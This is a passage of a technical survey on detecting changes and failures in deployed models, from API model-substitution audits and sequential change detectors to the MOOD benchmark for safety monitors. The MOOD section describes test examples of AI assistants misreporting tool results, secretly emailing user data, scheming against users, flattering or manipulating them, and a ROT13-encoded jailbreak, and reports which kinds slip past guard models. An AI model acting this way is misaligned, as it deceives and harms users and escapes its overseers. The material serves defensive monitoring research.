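A low FID does not guarantee good images. According to *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), the best generators now get a better FID than real photographs held back from the reference set, although their images are still clearly distinguishable from real ones. The generators lose this advantage when the embeddings come from several other networks. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites the opposite error, in which diffusion models' pictures of faces get a worse FID than people's ratings would suggest.

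Image processing causes part of the trouble. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) reports that the method of resizing or compressing images can change FID, and that degrading images sometimes improves the score. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) finds that the choice of reference images also affects the score, even with a newer embedding network or with MMD in place of the Fréchet distance. Even when an alarm is correct, an operator can't tell from a single number what changed. To address this, *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) splits the distance into exact shares for different directions in the embedding space.

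Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, objected that FID does not separate fidelity (whether the images are realistic) from diversity (whether they cover the full range of real images). They proposed density and coverage, two of the four measures T3 later used on text. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that all current fidelity and diversity metrics are flawed. They ran six of each, but not FID, through simple tests on artificial data, and every metric failed many of them. All twelve failed when two distributions differed greatly in one dimension and were identical in many others.

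Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms. Density, for example, should be about 1 for a perfect match, but it reached about 200 for some distributions that didn't match. They accept that an imperfect metric can still be useful. But to the objection that artificial data are unrealistic, they reply that a metric that fails in many simple cases is unlikely to work in complicated ones.

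The lack of an absolute scale matters less for drift detection, because the operator only needs to know whether a value has left its usual range. The failure when only one dimension changes is a more serious problem, since a real fault may affect only one feature of the output.

### Has the model behind an interface changed?

Many companies use a language model through another company's interface (API) and can't inspect the model itself. For this situation, researchers have developed audits that compare the model's current replies with a baseline, such as its replies last month or those of a published version.

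These audits test whether the model has changed since the baseline, not whether it has drifted from its training data. If the assistant already had the wrong refund rule when the company recorded the baseline, the audit will miss the error. The audit should also detect an update that brings the assistant closer to its training data, since that is still a change.

Gao and colleagues used MMD to audit 31 endpoints in summer 2024. Each endpoint was one of four Llama models served by one of nine companies. They compared each endpoint with the weights Meta published and accepted it if it matched them at either full or 16-bit precision. Eleven of the 31 matched neither. One differed from the published model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. A large distance does not necessarily mean worse answers. On a programming benchmark, the distance between two versions explained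 only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

A provider may serve the right model with different settings, such as a higher temperature (which makes token choice more random) or a repetition penalty. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore sets its threshold high enough to accept 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. With thresholds set this way, an adapted MMD test never detected a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests with a cheaper model.

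*API-TAIL*'s own test does better because it separates a change of settings from a substitute model. A change of settings shifts the surprise of all the replies, while a substitute adds a few replies that remain surprising after the auditor corrects for that shift, and the test counts those few. For the main substitute in each of four settings, it detected the 10% substitution 33% to 100% of the time, and it flagged each honest endpoint at most 6.9% of the time. It missed one older version of a model entirely when replies were long. It also requires the published weights, so it can't audit a closed model. *KBF* (2026) needs only access to an official endpoint, and it compares that endpoint's answers with a reseller's. It detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and rejected none of 16 unchanged models.

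### Tracking the probabilities of a single token

Some providers return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the reply. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the prompt "x", request one token, and record these values. They repeat the request many times, because computing noise makes the values fluctuate even when the model is the same. If token i has an average log probability of aᵢ in one period and bᵢ in another, the statistic for m tokens is

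S = (1/m) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.

In a test on 290 slightly altered copies of five small models, the method had an AUROC of 0.915, against 0.670 for the MMD test. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year instead of $146.

The researchers then checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for over four months. They compared each run of 24 samples with the next and raised an alarm only if S met two conditions:

- S was at least 12 standard deviations above its own running mean.
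- S was above 1.0, which means that the tokens' probabilities had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7.

The first condition prevents constant alarms from endpoints that always fluctuate. The second prevents an alarm when a very stable endpoint moves by a tiny amount.

This rule found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Nobody outside the providers knows how many were real. Two providers did not respond to the researchers' questions, and two declined to give details. The method misses changes that affect only later tokens, such as a tendency to end replies sooner. It also needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on a large marketplace returned.

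### Prompts on which the model is undecided

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues get similar sensitivity from the text alone. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely first token of the output.

A model computes a score, called a logit, for each token. At temperature T, the odds between two tokens are e^(difference in logits / T), so two tokens with equal logits are equally likely at any temperature. Suppose an update lowers one of those logits by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the split between the two tokens becomes 50.25% to 49.75%, which would take a huge sample to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, the odds become e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, and the token with the lower logit almost never appears.

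To find border inputs, the researchers send many short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those whose answers differ. They found at least one on 78% of 131 endpoints. They record 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs, and each later check needs three new answers per prompt. On a benchmark of altered models, the method reached an AUROC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The closest text-only competitor reached 0.88 and cost $67.

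In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which requests for a Mistral model went to a different, larger model. The method's extreme sensitivity makes it cheap to run, but it also means that an alarm is a poor guide to how much the model's ordinary replies have changed.

### When a significant difference is trivial

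A standard two-sample test checks for any difference, and a large enough sample will reveal one in almost any live system. Suppose a word goes from 2.0 to 2.1 appearances per 1,000 replies. By the earlier formula, the company would need about 3.2 million replies from each period to detect this with 80% power. It collects that many in 32 days, so a difference of one appearance per 10,000 replies would probably be statistically significant by then.

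Dima and colleagues compared two batches of 22,000 texts, one with 1% of its texts from a newer model and the other with 5%. The largest gap between their perplexity distributions was only 1.5 percentage points, but the p-value was 0.019. With 1,000 texts per batch, a gap would have to be about 6 points to be significant at the 5% level.

The solution is to choose a minimum effect size, δ, in advance and test whether the change is larger than that. The company could raise an alarm only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the change lies beyond δ. If δ is 1 appearance per 1,000 replies, a change from 2.0 to 2.1 raises no alarm, because the interval with 3.2 million replies per period runs from about 0.03 to 0.17. A change from 2 to 5.5 exceeds δ, but showing that with 80% power takes about 9,400 replies per period, instead of the 4,800 needed to show that the rate changed at all.

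Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, build a minimum effect size, ε, into an audit. They give the same prompts to the baseline model and the current one, and a separate program scores each reply from 0 to 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. The test keeps a running total, W, which starts at 1. After each prompt, it multiplies W by

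(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where b is the score of the baseline's reply and b′ that of the current model's. The function φ is a small neural network, trained on the earlier prompts to give higher values to the baseline's scores than to the current model's. This resembles the classifier test, except that the network sees only the behaviour scores and not the text.

The test raises an alarm when W reaches 20, because W has at most a 5% chance of ever getting that high if the behaviour has changed by no more than ε. If W grows by 1% per prompt, it reaches 20 after about 300 prompts. In experiments with ε set to 0, the test caught nearly 80% of even the least altered models within 2,000 prompts, with a false alarm rate below 5%.

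Richter and colleagues suggest basing the limit, ε, on variation that the operator already accepts. In one experiment, they set it to the amount a model's toxicity scores changed under different sampling settings. In another, they set it to the change caused by adding worked examples to a translation prompt. With that limit, the test nearly always detected a switch to a model that translated much better within 100 prompts. The alarm was correct even though the new model was better, because the behaviour had changed by more than ε.

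To set any such limit, the company must judge which changes matter. One more "goblin" per 1,000 replies may be acceptable, but one more reply per 100,000 that explains how to alter a visa is not. The company would have to examine about 300,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing one such case, so it still needs a monitor that checks each reply for rare and serious faults.

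## How can a monitor run for months without false alarms piling up?

Suppose the travel company compares each day's replies with the reference set, using a test at the 5% level. If nothing changes and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Over a year, the company should expect about 18 false alarms.

A stricter test gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. The average run length is the average number of observations before the first false alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the average number of observations between a real change and the alarm. For the daily test, the average run length is 20 days. An observation can also be much smaller than a day's replies. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measures both quantities in tokens, for a monitor that tries to detect when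 a language model starts making things up.

### Adding up small deviations

A daily test ignores the evidence from earlier days, so a week of slightly high scores may never set it off. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds this evidence up. If z_t is the average score on day t, in standard deviations above its normal level, the chart is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − 0.5),

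with S_0 = 0. The company raises an alarm when S_t exceeds 4. On normal days z averages 0, so subtracting 0.5 pulls the sum down. The floor at zero matters because a long normal period would otherwise build up a large negative sum, which a real change would have to cancel before it could raise an alarm.

In this invented example, the average score rises by about one standard deviation from day 6.

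| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

The alarm comes on day 11, although no single day is unusual. If the daily averages are normally distributed, this chart runs for about 340 days on average before a false alarm, and it detects a rise of one standard deviation after about 8 days on average. A daily test with the same false alarm rate would need a threshold of 2.75 standard deviations and would take about 25 days to detect the same rise.

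Because 0.5 is half the rise that the company wants to detect, z − 0.5 is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the distributions after and before the rise. When both distributions are known, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any method with the same average run length (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022, *E-detectors*), but a company that monitors free text knows neither distribution.

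### Betting that something has changed

Testing by betting can detect a change without knowing the new distribution in advance. A bettor starts with €1 and, before each new reply, stakes part of the money on the reply differing from the reference set in some way. The payoffs are set so that the bettor can't expect to gain if nothing has changed, which makes a growing fortune evidence of a change. The running total in Richter and colleagues' audit works this way.

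Suppose 10% of approved replies contain an apology, and the bettor thinks apologies have become more common. The return r is 1 for a reply with an apology and 0 for one without, minus the normal average of 0.1. With a stake of λ = 0.5, each reply multiplies the bettor's money by 1 + λr, which is 1.45 after an apology and 0.95 otherwise. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 1.45 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1.

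If 40% of replies now contain an apology, the average multiplier is 1.15.

A bettor who starts long before the change will probably be broke when it comes. After 1,000 normal replies, this one typically has about a hundredth of a cent left, because the average of €1 depends on a few very lucky runs. Shin and colleagues therefore start a new bettor with €1 at every reply and add up everyone's money. If all the bettors place the same bet, the total is

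M_t = (1 + M_(t−1))(1 + λ_t r_t), with M_0 = 0.

After two replies without an apology and two with one, the total goes from 0.95 to 1.85, 4.14 and 7.45.

The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α. If nothing has changed, each reply brings in €1 of new money and the bets add nothing on average. The expected total at the time of the alarm, τ, therefore can't exceed the expected number of replies until then. Since the total at the alarm is at least 1/α,

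1/α ≤ E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ],

and E[τ] is the average run length. Shin and colleagues call any non-negative process that obeys the second inequality at every possible stopping time an e-detector. Counting only the richest bettor's money, instead of the total, gives a version of CUSUM.

### Choosing α for a busy stream

This run length is measured in replies, not days. Setting α to 0.001 guarantees an average of only 1,000 replies before a false alarm, which allows 100 false alarms a day if the model sends 100,000 replies a day. At the same traffic, setting α to one in a million allows one false alarm every ten days.

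The stricter setting can add little delay. Once 40% of replies contain an apology, a bettor's money typically grows by about 12.5% per reply, so it takes roughly 60 replies to reach €1,000 and 120 to reach €1 million. A subtler change would take much longer to detect, but the delay would still grow only with the logarithm of 1/α.

*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out that a monitor can meet a target for average run length even if its false alarms are bunched at the start. For example, a rule that alarms at the first reply half the time, and otherwise waits two million replies, has an average run length of about one million. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) shows that e-detectors limit these early false alarms. Their inequality also holds if the company stops at reply t, so the chance of a false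 alarm by then is at most αt. With α at one in a million, the chance of a false alarm in the first day's 100,000 replies is at most 10%.

The company could ask for a stricter guarantee, such as a 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. A single bettor who starts with €1 and raises the alarm at €20 meets this limit, but the bettor's losses during a long normal period delay detection. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, found that the median delay of one such monitor grew roughly ninefold when the change came after 4,000 normal observations. Their method divides the €1 among bettors who start betting at different times and hold their shares in cash until then. It detected changes two to five times faster after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations. They also prove that, under this guarantee, the delay must grow at least logarithmically with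 the time before the change.

### Learning what to look for

The apology bettor had to know in advance that apologies mattered. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* that any measure fixed in advance involves a trade-off. A narrow measure, such as the number of apologies, is sensitive to the expected change but may miss all others. A broad measure, such as distance from the centre of the reference set, can respond to many changes but is less sensitive to each.

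Their monitor learns its measure from the stream:

1. Use the replies so far to estimate when a change may have begun.
2. Train a classifier to distinguish replies after that point from replies before it.
3. Apply the classifier to the next reply and subtract its average score on a calibration set of normal replies. The difference is the return r.

The bettor commits to a classifier before the next reply arrives, so a classifier that has only learned noise won't win on average. Because the calibration average approximates the true normal average, Zhou and colleagues can prove the run-length guarantee only in the limit of a large calibration set. In simulations, calibration sets of 30 were enough for run-length targets of up to 10,000 observations, but a set of 10 fell short at the longest target.

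One version of the monitor uses embeddings. Another has a language model propose yes-or-no questions about the outputs, and an ensemble averages the two. The researchers compared them with fixed monitors on three kinds of data:

- **Restaurant reviews:** the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%.
- **Bird photographs:** yellow bills went from 17% to 64% of the pictures, or white crowns from 30% to 95%.
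- **Clinical notes:** an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, drafted the notes and clinicians edited them, before and after a software update.

On the reviews, the question-based monitor was the fastest except for one given the true direction of the change, which was only slightly faster. The question-based monitor soon learned to check whether a review mentioned ambiance. A fixed monitor that used a written description of ambiance was slow, so knowing what will change may not be enough to choose a good measure. On the photographs, the ensemble was fastest, followed by the question-based monitor.

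All the learning monitors detected the scribe's update substantially faster than the fixed ones. Embeddings worked better than questions for detecting it, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the drafts, but the questions were more useful for explaining the change. In one stream, the share of drafts with unnecessary non-clinical content fell from 93% to 60%, which matched what rheumatologists had noticed.

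These streams had at most 350 outputs, and the question-based monitor cost a median of $2.26 per stream of reviews and $13.59 per stream of clinical notes. The travel company could afford to run it only on a sample of its replies.

### Ranking each reply among all earlier ones

A conformal test martingale makes the bet exactly fair without an estimate of the normal average. For each new reply, it computes a conformal p-value by ranking the reply's score among the calibration scores and the scores of all earlier replies. If the replies are exchangeable and the monitor breaks ties at random, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. They average 0.5, so multiplying the bettor's money by

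1 + λ(0.5 − p)

is a fair bet that p-values will be low. With λ = 1, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the money by 1.45.

The method's weakness is test-time contamination. After a change, the new kind of reply joins the comparison group and starts to look normal. Suppose 1,000 normal replies precede a fault that makes every reply score higher than any of them. The first faulty reply has a p-value of about 0.001. After 1,000 faulty replies, half the group is faulty, and new p-values average 0.25. After 9,000, they average 0.45, and each new bet adds little evidence of a change. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) sets out to remove this contamination.

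*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) limits the contamination from ℓ new replies after T normal ones to ℓ/(T + ℓ). A long normal history therefore protects well, and the danger is greatest soon after launch. In simulations of early changes in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), only a small fraction of the martingales detected a change that lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. The fixed monitors in Zhou and colleagues' comparison were conformal martingales with few normal examples, so contamination may have slowed them too.

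### Reusing one reference set

The obvious remedy is to compare every reply with the same fixed calibration set, but then the p-values are dependent, as they are in a batch. With 99 calibration replies, a new normal reply has a 1 in 100 chance of outscoring them all. If it does, the next normal reply has a 2 in 101 chance. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, derive the general rule. If N of the earlier new replies fell into a particular gap between calibration scores, the t-th new reply falls there with probability

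(1 + N) / (n + t),

where n is the number of calibration replies. A bettor who treats the p-values as independent can profit from this pattern when nothing has changed.

If 10% of normal replies contain an apology, a calibration set of 30 has an 18% chance of including at most one. With exactly one, the apology bettor would take the normal rate to be 3.3%. The bettor's money would then typically grow by 2.5% per normal reply and reach €1 million in fewer than 600 replies. The average run length can still be long despite such cases, because calibration sets with too many apologies produce almost no alarms. A set of 30 therefore looks risky for a target of one million replies, which is a hundred times the longest target that Zhou and colleagues tested.

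Shaer and colleagues correct for this by charging the bettor a fee in proportion to the stake. The fee covers the largest likely error in the reference set, which at 95% confidence is

√(ln 40 / 2n).

With 10,000 calibration replies this is 0.014, so the bettor can expect to profit only if the average p-value moves more than that from 0.5, and smaller changes go undetected. In their experiments, the method beat ordinary conformal martingales when the reference set had more than about 500 examples.

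Kuang and Xia charge no fee and instead set the odds by their exact rule. In simulations with Shaer and colleagues' settings, this method reached 80% detection earlier every time. But they also prove that a fixed calibration size limits the power of every method that works for all distributions.

Leong (2026) applied no correction in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. The monitor ran 50 overlapping bettors on the scores of four safety classifiers and compared every score with the same 500 benign ones. For each classifier, it raised false alarms on 0% to 1% of 200 unchanged streams, compared with 2.0% to 9.5% for a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a sliding window.

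Leong calls this control empirical, not proven. Each p-value is valid on its own, but multiplying bets requires each bet to be fair given all the earlier results. Leong doesn't prove that this holds when the reference set is reused. The test was also easy, because Leong resampled the unchanged streams from the same 500 scores. On more varied traffic, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor's false alarm rate rose 5.4-fold unless Leong recalibrated it.

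### Adjusting for a change in requests

Exchangeability also fails when a storm brings more refund questions. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts to such changes by reweighting the calibration examples, as in the earlier refund example, but it estimates the weights as data arrive.

A separate martingale monitors the inputs alone and starts the reweighting when they change. If the main monitor then raises no alarm, the reweighting has corrected for the change. If both monitors raise an alarm, the inputs have probably moved too far from the calibration data for reweighting to correct. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the relationship between inputs and correct answers has probably changed.

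In a test on medical spending data, an ordinary martingale raised an alarm over a population change that left the predictions reliable, but WATCH did not. On three datasets with harmful changes, WATCH took an average of 116 to 190 observations to detect them, while a method that tracks prediction failures directly took 537 to 803. When both methods controlled the average run length instead of the chance of ever giving a false alarm, WATCH was clearly faster on only one of the three datasets.

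These experiments used models that predict numbers or classify images, and the scores depended on knowing the correct answer. The travel company would have to check each reply before WATCH could score it this way.

### Replies that depend on one another

Prinster and colleagues later corrected their proof that the weighted p-values are independent by adding an assumption they call bag sufficiency. It allows a new item to depend on which items came before, but not on their order. Conversations probably violate this assumption, because the order of earlier messages affects the next reply.

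Clustering can cause false alarms too. Suppose one customer in ten is angry, and every reply to an angry customer contains an apology. The overall rate is still 10%, but a conversation with ten apologies multiplies the bettor's money by 1.45¹⁰, or about 41. If replies were independent, the chance of ten apologies in a row would be one in ten billion. The company could reduce the problem by monitoring one random reply from each conversation, but this wouldn't help on a day when a cancelled ferry leads to thousands of apologies.

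Dependence is harder to avoid when a system changes itself in response to its own data. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) applied an e-detector with a threshold of 10,000 to clean runs of such a system. The detector raised at least 193 alarms in every run, with a median of 320. According to the paper, the average-run-length guarantee covers only the first false alarm, not the number that follow as the monitor restarts.

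## Do these monitors catch failures that safety classifiers miss?

These monitors catch some failures that safety classifiers miss. In the most direct test, by Feng and colleagues, adding two distributional-fit scores to a guard model raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. The combination still missed nearly all failures of three kinds, and one of the two scores flagged almost every harmless conversation in an unfamiliar language.

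The benchmark is called MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution. The researchers trained their own monitors on restricted data instead of collecting new failures. New failures would have been useful only briefly, since developers would soon train the next models on them.

### The seven held-out failures

The guard model's training prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with AI assistants. A language model wrote replies with varying levels of harmful intent, and a second model rated them so that the researchers could sort them into safe and unsafe. Four of the seven held-out kinds of failure involve unusual prompts:

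- **Jailbreaks:** one user asks how to sabotage an airliner's navigation system, with every letter shifted 13 places in the alphabet.
- **Missing tools:** the assistant misreports what its tools did. In one case a request to create a playlist returns an error, and the assistant announces that the playlist is ready.
- **Hidden tool calls:** the assistant secretly emails out the user's data while checking whether 17 is prime.
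- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes programs with security holes.

The other three pair ordinary prompts with unusual replies:

- **Scheming:** the assistant's written reasoning contains a plan to harm the user without being noticed.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user lavishly, whatever the user says.
- **Controlling:** the assistant subtly steers the user towards harmful actions.

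To check that these failures were absent from training, Feng and colleagues used a language model to look for each one in samples of the training and test data. The model found them in at least 92.8% of the relevant test conversations and at most 7.8% of the training conversations, and the researchers attribute most of the training matches to the model's errors. The test and training conversations also overlap in length and reading difficulty, so a monitor can't succeed by measuring either one.

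Each monitor's threshold allows false alarms on 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations. The combined score is

S = S_guard + λ × S_fit,

where S_fit is the perplexity, the Mahalanobis distance, or an average of the two after rescaling. The researchers choose the largest λ that doesn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations.

### What the extra scores caught

The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters.

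| Conversations | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
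| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The average includes the familiar unsafe conversations. Recall on the seven held-out kinds of failure alone rose from 31.3% to 39.2%, so 45% is too high an estimate for new kinds.

Detection improved most for jailbreaks. Combining perplexity with the guard model's score caught about 138 more of the 583 jailbreaks than the guard model did alone. Adding perplexity made detection of hidden tool calls worse, because a low perplexity can cancel out a suspicious guard score in a weighted sum. Tool calls follow a rigid format, which probably makes them easy to predict and so gives them low perplexity.

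The gain also depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the extra scores added at most 2.3 points to the average. At 2%, Mahalanobis distance raised the average from 44.1% to 56.3%.

Adding more guard models was no substitute. An ensemble of five averaged 37.1%, slightly worse than one, because their outputs were highly correlated.

### Why lies about tools and insecure code got through

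Feng and colleagues examined perplexity token by token. In one conversation, a user boasts of 13 murders and the assistant responds with praise. Many of the flattering words are surprising, so the average perplexity rises. In another, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator. Only a few of those tokens are surprising, so they have less effect on the average.

In a plot of the main directions of variation in the activations of Qwen2.5 32B, a larger guard model, familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies lay near the same line, so Mahalanobis distance added little to the guard score. Insecure code and tool deception lay farther from the line, and the distance brought the largest relative gains on these failures.

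Those relative gains can mislead. Recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative gain, but about 97% of it still went undetected. Recall on jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%.

The researchers suggest that a network can collapse distinctions that its training didn't require, as the image classifier described earlier did with cats and dogs. Yet the combined monitor did best with the guard model's activations at the last token, averaging 44.8%. Five other choices, including three that used the model before guard training, gave 39.3% to 40.6%. The published comparison of these six choices uses the held-out failures themselves, so part of the lead may come from picking the best one.

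### Larger models and broader training

For Qwen2.5 guard models used alone, average recall rose with model size, from 29.3% at 1.5 billion parameters to 36.0% at 32 billion. Adding both scores to the smallest guard raised its recall to 36.7%, slightly above the 32-billion-parameter guard's, though the perplexity score requires a second small model.

In the Gemma models, however, average recall with both scores fell from 45.7% at 9 billion parameters to 40.8% at 27 billion. Feng and colleagues suspect the larger model needed different training settings.

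They also trained the guard on more kinds of failure, holding out one kind at a time and adding the other six to the training data. With Gemma 2 9B, recall reached 81.6% on scheming and 40.7% on hidden tool calls, but only 1.9% on insecure code. Average recall over the seven kinds was 51.8%, compared with 39.2% from adding both scores to the original guard.

Some of this improvement comes from similarities between the test sets. For example, training on hidden tool calls alone raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. The researchers conclude that diverse training data can't be relied on to cover every new failure, and the result for insecure code supports this. But an operator who already has examples of several new failures would probably gain more by training on them than by adding a fit score. The experiment did not try combining the two methods.

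### The price in harmless Swahili

To measure false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar text, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. They kept the thresholds that gave a 1% false-alarm rate on familiar conversations.

| Monitor | False alarms on harmless Swahili |
|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 98.4% |
| With both | 97.8% |
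| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

If 1% of the travel company's 100,000 daily replies were in Swahili, the monitor with Mahalanobis distance would flag about 984 of those 1,000 and raise 990 false alarms on the rest. Perplexity looks like the better choice here because it achieved about 70% of Mahalanobis distance's gain in average recall while flagging a ninth as many Swahili replies.

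Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set cut the false alarms from 98.4% to 7.6% and left average recall at 44.8%. The covariance matrix suggests how so few examples can matter. Suppose 40,000 reference conversations have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 200 units out. That direction adds 200², or 40,000, to their squared distance. Twenty Swahili examples raise the variance from 1 to about

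1 + (20 / 40,000) × 200² = 21,

which reduces the contribution to about 1,900. Other directions barely change, so the monitor can still detect failures that deviate in those.

An operator can make this repair only after someone knows about the harmless novelty. Until then, the 98.4% figure applies. The experiment shows that an operator can quickly stop most repeat alarms about Swahili, but not that the monitor will raise no false alarms when customers start writing in Finnish. A smaller novelty than a new language might cause fewer alarms.

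The same 20 examples would also make harmful Swahili replies look more normal, but the benchmark contains no harmful Swahili, so it can't measure this effect. The guard model's 0% doesn't show that it can detect harmful Swahili, because a guard that gave every Swahili conversation a low score would also get 0%.

### Why "Trust The Typical" seems to disagree

Ganguly and colleagues report a much better result for T3, their monitor based on neighbourhood measures. They built it from safe prompts that they describe as English and tested it on harmful prompts in 14 languages. One version's AUROC was between 0.977 and 0.982 in every language.

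This test, almost the reverse of the Swahili one, compares harmful prompts in each language with a general collection of safe prompts, not with harmless prompts in the same language. A monitor that flagged every German text would do very well on the German part but would be useless to a German-speaking customer. T3 did equally well on harmful English, so language can't fully explain its results, but the test doesn't measure how often T3 flags harmless German.

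Its results on specialised subjects have the same gap. T3 had an AUROC above 0.99 on prompts that break rules about computer code, but the safe prompts in that test came from the general collection. In a separate test on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the reference set included 3,500 prompts of that kind, which makes this test similar to the Swahili test after the repair.

The embeddings may also cause a real difference between T3 and MOOD. T3 uses three general-purpose embedding networks, at least one of which was chosen for its multilingual abilities in another part of the paper. A multilingual network should place a translation near the original. MOOD's distance uses the activations of a guard model whose training data contained almost no Swahili. T3 might therefore raise fewer alarms on harmless Swahili, and running it on MOOD's 500 translations would show whether it does.

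T3 and MOOD also use different harmful examples. T3's tests use prompts, mostly from datasets with their own topics and styles. Three of MOOD's failures follow ordinary prompts, so a monitor that checks only the prompt can't detect them. When Ganguly and colleagues used preferred and rejected replies from HH-RLHF as their safe and harmful texts, every method performed at about chance level. They attribute this to the dataset, where even preferred replies contain profanity and the two replies may differ by a single word.

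### What T3's false alarm figures measure

Ganguly and colleagues say their FPR95 counts false alarms, but their published numbers fit the other meaning described earlier, which counts misses. Their test on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones had 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones. One version of T3 scored 22.17%, which is 133 of the 600 toxic prompts but not a whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. In another test, with 250 safe prompts and 46 jailbreaks, the figure was 4.35%, or 2 of the 46 jailbreaks.

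The figures therefore appear to give the share of harmful prompts that T3 misses when it flags 5% of safe ones. The earlier figures for dropping T3's recall and coverage measures also need to be corrected from false alarms to misses.

On this reading, the results don't show that T3 raises few false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, five times MOOD's, the better version of T3 caught 81% to 98% of the harmful texts in six collections of toxic language. On six collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks, its two versions caught between 12% and 84%.

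T3 did better than the safety classifiers on some datasets and worse on others. It missed 2% of one set of offensive tweets, while the best competitor, a commercial service called Perspective API, missed 52%. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, T3 missed at least 58.5%, while a version of the guard model Llama Guard missed 36%. These results compare separate monitors, so they don't show how many of the failures T3 caught would have been missed by a classifier. MOOD addresses that question more directly by adding scores to a guard model.

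T3's recall measure depends on the size of the batch as well as its contents. For a text from the same distribution as the reference set, it averages k/n, where n is the number of texts in the batch. A safe text would therefore score 25 times higher on average in a batch of 600 than in a batch of 15,000. A fair test has to score safe and harmful texts in batches of the same size, or batch size alone could separate them.

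### When perplexity beats distance

In MOOD, Mahalanobis distance improved average recall slightly more than perplexity did. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *AP-OOD*, using Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on the Pile, a large, varied text collection. They tested both measures on 4chan and Twitter posts, company reports, articles about long Covid and clinical notes. Perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.678 for Mahalanobis distance. On 4chan posts, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.353, which means it usually rated a post as more normal than a text from the Pile.

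On news summaries the order reversed, and distance scored higher than perplexity (0.860 versus 0.638). Hofmann and colleagues explain that an article has many valid summaries, so even a good one can have high perplexity. In translation, where the source text determines most of the output, the two scores were about equal. Their explanation doesn't fit the Pile result, because ordinary text can continue in even more ways than a summary can.

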